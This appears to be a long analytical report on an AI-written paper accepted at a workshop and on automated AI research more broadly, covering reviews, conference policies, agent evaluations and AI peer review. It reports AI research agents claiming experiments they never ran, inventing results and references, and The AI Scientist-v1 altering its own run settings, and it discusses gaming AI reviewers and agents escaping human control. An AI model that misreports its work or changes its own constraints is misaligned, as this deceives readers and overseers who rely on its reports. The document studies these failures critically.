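The reviewers questioned the motivation and scope of the study but not its account of the experiment. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 praised the idea of "squeezing the hidden representations", so the highest score was based partly on a method that the system never ran. The same reviewer praised the finding about operator complexity and complained that the paper tested only one architecture. The appendix covered two others, but ICBINB did not require reviewers to read appendices.

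A careful reader might have suspected the overlap, since the paper's examples used single digits and 1,000 expressions is a lot to draw from such a small set. But the paper stated that the test expressions were new, and few workshop reviewers would check such a claim. R&D World credited reviewers with noticing contradictions between the paper's claims and its data, but that criticism appears in the team's own review, not in the two published workshop reviews.

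### The two rejected papers

One rejected paper studied how wrong labels in the training data affect calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It claimed that a standard correction called temperature scaling brought "limited improvements", but the system never ran that experiment. The code defined the correction but never used it, and the team suspects that the system mistakenly reported the plan as a result at the writing stage. The text also gave a peak calibration error of 0.35, while the figure showed about 0.23. Both published reviews gave the paper a 3. One reviewer called it unfinished, citing unreadable figures and question marks in place of references.

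The pest-detection paper claimed to study "multi-dataset training", but the system had trained separate models on satellite photos, medical images and everyday objects, none of which has an obvious connection to pests. The code contained an earlier, failed attempt to train one model on all three datasets. The system instead used a version that ran without errors but did not match the idea, which shows the weakness of the "non-buggy" label in practice. The paper also drew conclusions about real farms without testing on any.

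Reviewers gave the pest paper 3, 7 and 4. The 7 equals the accepted paper's highest score, but the team gave the pest paper only 3 out of 10, so a favourable reviewer could evidently miss a lot. Many of the faults in the two rejected papers were visible in the papers themselves, while the worst faults in the accepted paper were hidden in its code.

### Objections to the result

In TechCrunch's report on the announcement, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, objected that people had picked the outputs they thought might be accepted. He thinks the result shows what people and AI can do together rather than what AI can do alone.

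Yamada and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes peer review, "not what fraction of the time it can do so". They compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. In the *Nature* article, they add that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same papers, but it would also have produced others and cost more to run.

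This reply is enough to defend the narrow claim, because choosing a paper doesn't change what is in it, and the system did write one that reviewers scored above the threshold. But much of Guzdial's point still holds, because recognising which ideas and results are worth pursuing is part of doing research, and here people did some of it. The success rate is also unknown. One in three is probably too high an estimate for unselected papers, since people had already removed those they thought weaker. Submitting three papers also made it more likely that at least one would get through. If each had only a 30% chance, that would happen about two times in three.

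Mike Cook, an AI researcher at King's College London, raised other doubts in the same report. He noted that junior researchers often review for workshops and argued that it may be easier for an AI to write convincingly about a failure. The reviewers' seniority is unknown, but one of the two who published their reviews gave the paper a 6 with a confidence of 2 out of 5, which on the workshop's scale means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The other gave it a 7 with a confidence of 4.

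Sakana AI defends its choice of workshop by saying that the workshop covers a broad range of topics and that science needs somewhere to publish negative results. Both points are fair, but they don't address Cook's criticism. Showing that a method improves accuracy usually requires working code, but a faulty experiment can easily show no improvement. The accepted paper reported no improvement from a test that could hardly have detected one, and its reviewers praised it for analysing why the method failed.

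## The debate over AI-written papers and automated AI research

### Norms and dangers

In the technical report, Yamada and colleagues argue that AI-written papers should always carry a clear label in public, and that researchers who test such papers in peer review should submit only a few and get permission first. They leave open whether reviewers should see the label. Reviewers who know that an AI wrote a paper may judge it differently, so it might be fairer to assess the work first and reveal its origin afterwards. The workshop experiment was a compromise in which reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones.

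Yamada and colleagues warn in their *Nature* article that automated paper-writing could overwhelm peer review, inflate researchers' credentials, reuse other people's ideas without credit, put scientists out of work, and lead to unethical or dangerous experiments.

Peer review is already under strain. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and that its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people. Verma notes that the surge coincided with better language models, but the timing doesn't show how many of the extra papers an AI wrote.

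According to the *Nature* article, both versions of The AI Scientist are under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may use, change or sell the software if they pass on the licence and copyright notices. The licence sets no conditions on papers written with the program, so users can leave off the label without violating the licence, though doing so breaks a norm.

### What the conferences require

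ICLR's rules are the closest to what Yamada and his co-authors wanted. For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2025) told authors and reviewers to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for the output. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* now also requires every paper to include a section on AI use that states whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, implemented methods or interpreted results. ICLR recommends disclosing that AI drafted the text but does not require it. If a language model produces a substantial falsehood, ICLR treats it as an ethics violation by the authors.

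ICLR's policy doesn't forbid a paper by The AI Scientist-v2 if the named authors take responsibility for everything in it, but the paper would need a long disclosure of how AI was used. Reviewers would see the disclosure, since it is part of the paper, so they would know about the AI's role when judging the work.

For 2027, ICLR also limits each author to 20 papers. Each author may submit only one paper on which no author has the publication record needed to serve as a reviewer. ICLR says it set these limits because submissions are growing rapidly. The limits apply whether or not an AI wrote the papers.

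In its main track, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to describe agents and language models only where these are an important or unusual part of the method. The rules are much stricter for position papers, which argue for a view. People must write substantially all of the text and may use AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes. The chairs explain in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* that NeurIPS ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, which gave 28% of them the maximum score, up from 8% in 2025. After stricter checks, the chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review. For another 123, they asked for evidence of the authors' own work, such as earlier drafts. A detector like this examines only the prose, so it would miss an AI-run experiment that a person had written up.

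ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has focused mainly on reviewers. Under its *LLM Policy*, some reviewers may not use language models at all, while others may use them to understand a paper or polish a review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers linked to them had broken rules they had agreed to. ICML also now treats all of an author's submissions to the conference as prior work when judging each one, to deter authors from submitting many small variations on one theme, a problem it says generative AI makes worse.

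The preprint site arXiv, where most machine learning papers first appear, told researchers in 2023 not to list AI tools as authors and said that each named author is responsible for the whole paper. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting survey and position papers that had not already passed peer review.

These rules deal mostly with disclosure, volume and prose. They do little about faults like the 57% data overlap in the accepted workshop paper, which the team found by checking the code. ICLR encourages authors to submit their code, but reviewers don't have to look at it.

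### Independent tests of AI research systems

Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart published an early outside evaluation of The AI Scientist-v1 in 2025. Five of its twelve experiments failed to run properly, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers, according to the summary in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). These results are mainly of historical interest because they describe a 2024 system that needed templates.

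A larger test followed in May 2026. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, gave three general-purpose coding agents short guidelines and a topic, and left them to do the rest. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.5. Each agent ran three times on each of 13 computer science topics, and together they produced 117 papers at about $9 apiece.

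The researchers first scored the papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the manuscript. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, while a sample of human submissions to ICLR 2025, weighted by the conference's acceptance rate, averaged 5.42. These similar scores are weak evidence of similar quality, because the tool hardly distinguishes good papers from bad ones. It gave accepted human papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25, while human reviewers' scores for the same two groups differed by 1.52.

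Next, the three agents reviewed every paper again, this time with access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers examined each paper and its files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts its code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
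| Fake or wrong references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Kimi Code sometimes made up results or reported comparisons it had never run. Claude Code occasionally did so when an experiment failed. Codex was far more reliable, partly because it attempted less, and it often presented its papers as pilot studies. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

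The differences between the agents are the most useful part of this test, because they show that the amount of false reporting depends on the agent. The drop in scores is harder to interpret. The second round used different reviewers as well as more information, so access to the code may explain only part of the drop. Nobody inspected the code behind the human papers in the same way, so the test can't show how much more often the agents' papers contradict their code than human papers do. All three models are also several releases old.

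Other work supports the main finding that reading the paper alone is not enough. In an audit by Luo and colleagues, half the cases contained a hidden fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, the auditors were right 53.7% of the time with only the paper and 81.5% with the files from the research process. The developers of another system, described in *FARS* (2026), had people check its papers against the code and logs, and 21 of the 282 reviews (7.4%) reported fabricated results.

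Many of the unsupported numbers in AI-written papers may be misattributed rather than invented. On a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each tackled fifteen open research problems, and an AI judge passed 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept most of these errors. The pass rate is also uncertain, since a second AI judge passed twice as many papers as the first in a sample of 30.

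### Whether AI should review papers

If people can't keep up with the papers, AI could review them too. The strongest evidence for AI review comes from King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 drafts and 134 human reviews from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

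In one condition, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts under the same instructions. In another, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web. The main judge was GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, and former journal editors compared a sample of the pairs. The AI reviews did better than the human reviews on every measure. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Because an AI judge might prefer AI prose, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked reviewers' claims against the drafts.

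Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews had closer results. King and Worthington cite a study at *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite one at a cardiology journal, where editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria. In a CMU study, scientists assessed reviews comment by comment, and GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

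A *Science News* article by Ananya (2026), *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, covers the case against using AI to vet science. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) found that superficial rewording, with no change to the science, could raise AI reviewers' scores by about one point out of ten. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes another test, in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers.

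Both sides can be right because they tested different things. The writers in King and Worthington's study wanted advice on their drafts and had no reason to trick the reviewer. An AI might give them better comments than an expert would and still score a paper higher for a slicker abstract. That weakness matters much more when a score decides whether a conference accepts the paper than when the review is only advice. Gal's published figures are for two smaller models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini, so stronger ones may be harder to fool.

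There is good reason to offer authors AI reviews before they submit, but much less reason to let AI make the decisions. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, or what would happen if whole fields switched to them. Their AI reviewer also worked without the authors' code, so their result doesn't show that it would catch the kind of fault Zhang and colleagues found in the agents' files.

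### Could automated AI research outrun its checkers?

Most machine learning experiments run entirely on computers, so many copies of an automated researcher could work at once, day and night. If their results led to better models, those models could do better research, and progress could speed up with each round. Yamada and colleagues provide some support for this in the *Nature* article. Papers written by newer models scored higher with their Automated Reviewer, and they cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. They think the pace of discovery "could accelerate dramatically", and they mostly welcome that prospect.

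The safety worry is that human checking would not keep pace. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, an agent took between 4 and 13 hours on average to produce a paper, and two researchers then had to check each paper and its files. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), automated systems already outperform experts on some problems where a program can score the result, and some of their findings go back into the infrastructure for building AI. The survey also reports that where the result needs scientific judgement, these systems produce work faster than anyone can verify it.

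A program can measure whether a model trains faster or scores higher on a test, but deciding whether the model is safe to release takes judgement. Automating AI research could therefore make models more capable well before it makes people better at checking whether they are safe.

Zhang and colleagues are sceptical that current systems are close to this. They write that The AI Scientist and similar projects "primarily establish feasibility rather than quality". When they gave Codex faster chips, its average score on the topics they reran fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and they concluded that the bottleneck was the design of experiments rather than computing power. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found that AI systems given the background to 152 papers that ICLR had chosen for talks often failed to arrive at the key decisions the human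 researchers had made. A different decision isn't necessarily a worse one, though, which weakens this as evidence against the systems.

If the sceptics are right, automation will for now produce many papers and little progress. But their evidence concerns particular models and could soon be out of date. It also offers little reassurance about oversight, because many unreliable results need more checking than a few good ones.

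Part of the sceptical case is already out of date. In April 2025, Yamada and colleagues wrote that automated systems struggled to come up with important new ideas. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs concern the permanent, which is computed from a square grid of numbers much like the determinant but without the minus signs. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

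After these proofs, it is no longer plausible that AI can only rearrange known results. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI-written machine learning papers are reliable. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and mathematicians had chosen the question decades earlier. No comparable program can confirm that an experiment tests what its paper claims. The accepted workshop paper's code ran without errors, but its test repeated questions from training.

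### What the authors wrote about safety

The AI Scientist-v1 sometimes altered the settings of its own runs, and Lu and colleagues recommended running such a system in a strict sandbox, an isolated environment with limited storage and internet access.

The technical report on version 2 and the *Nature* article both say little about safety, given that the system is meant to automate AI research. The report's abstract says it discusses "the role of AI in science, including AI safety", but the main text hardly does. Its section on limitations and ethics covers acceptance rates, disclosure and the abuse of peer review, but not the risks of a system that writes and runs its own code. The report comes closest to discussing safety when it briefly mentions, under related work, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The *Nature* article goes a little further. It names dangerous experiments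 as a risk and calls, in one sentence, for more research on keeping open-ended AI safe and in line with human values.

Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that AI agents pursuing goals of their own could escape human control. They propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. People could use it in research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm.

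Despite the similar name, Scientist AI is close to the opposite of The AI Scientist, which chooses a question, writes code and runs it. Scientist AI wouldn't act, so it would leave experiments to people or to separately controlled machines. That would probably be slower, and companies racing to automate research may not accept the delay. In 2025 it was also only a research plan. But it would be well suited to checking, which is what automated research most lacks.
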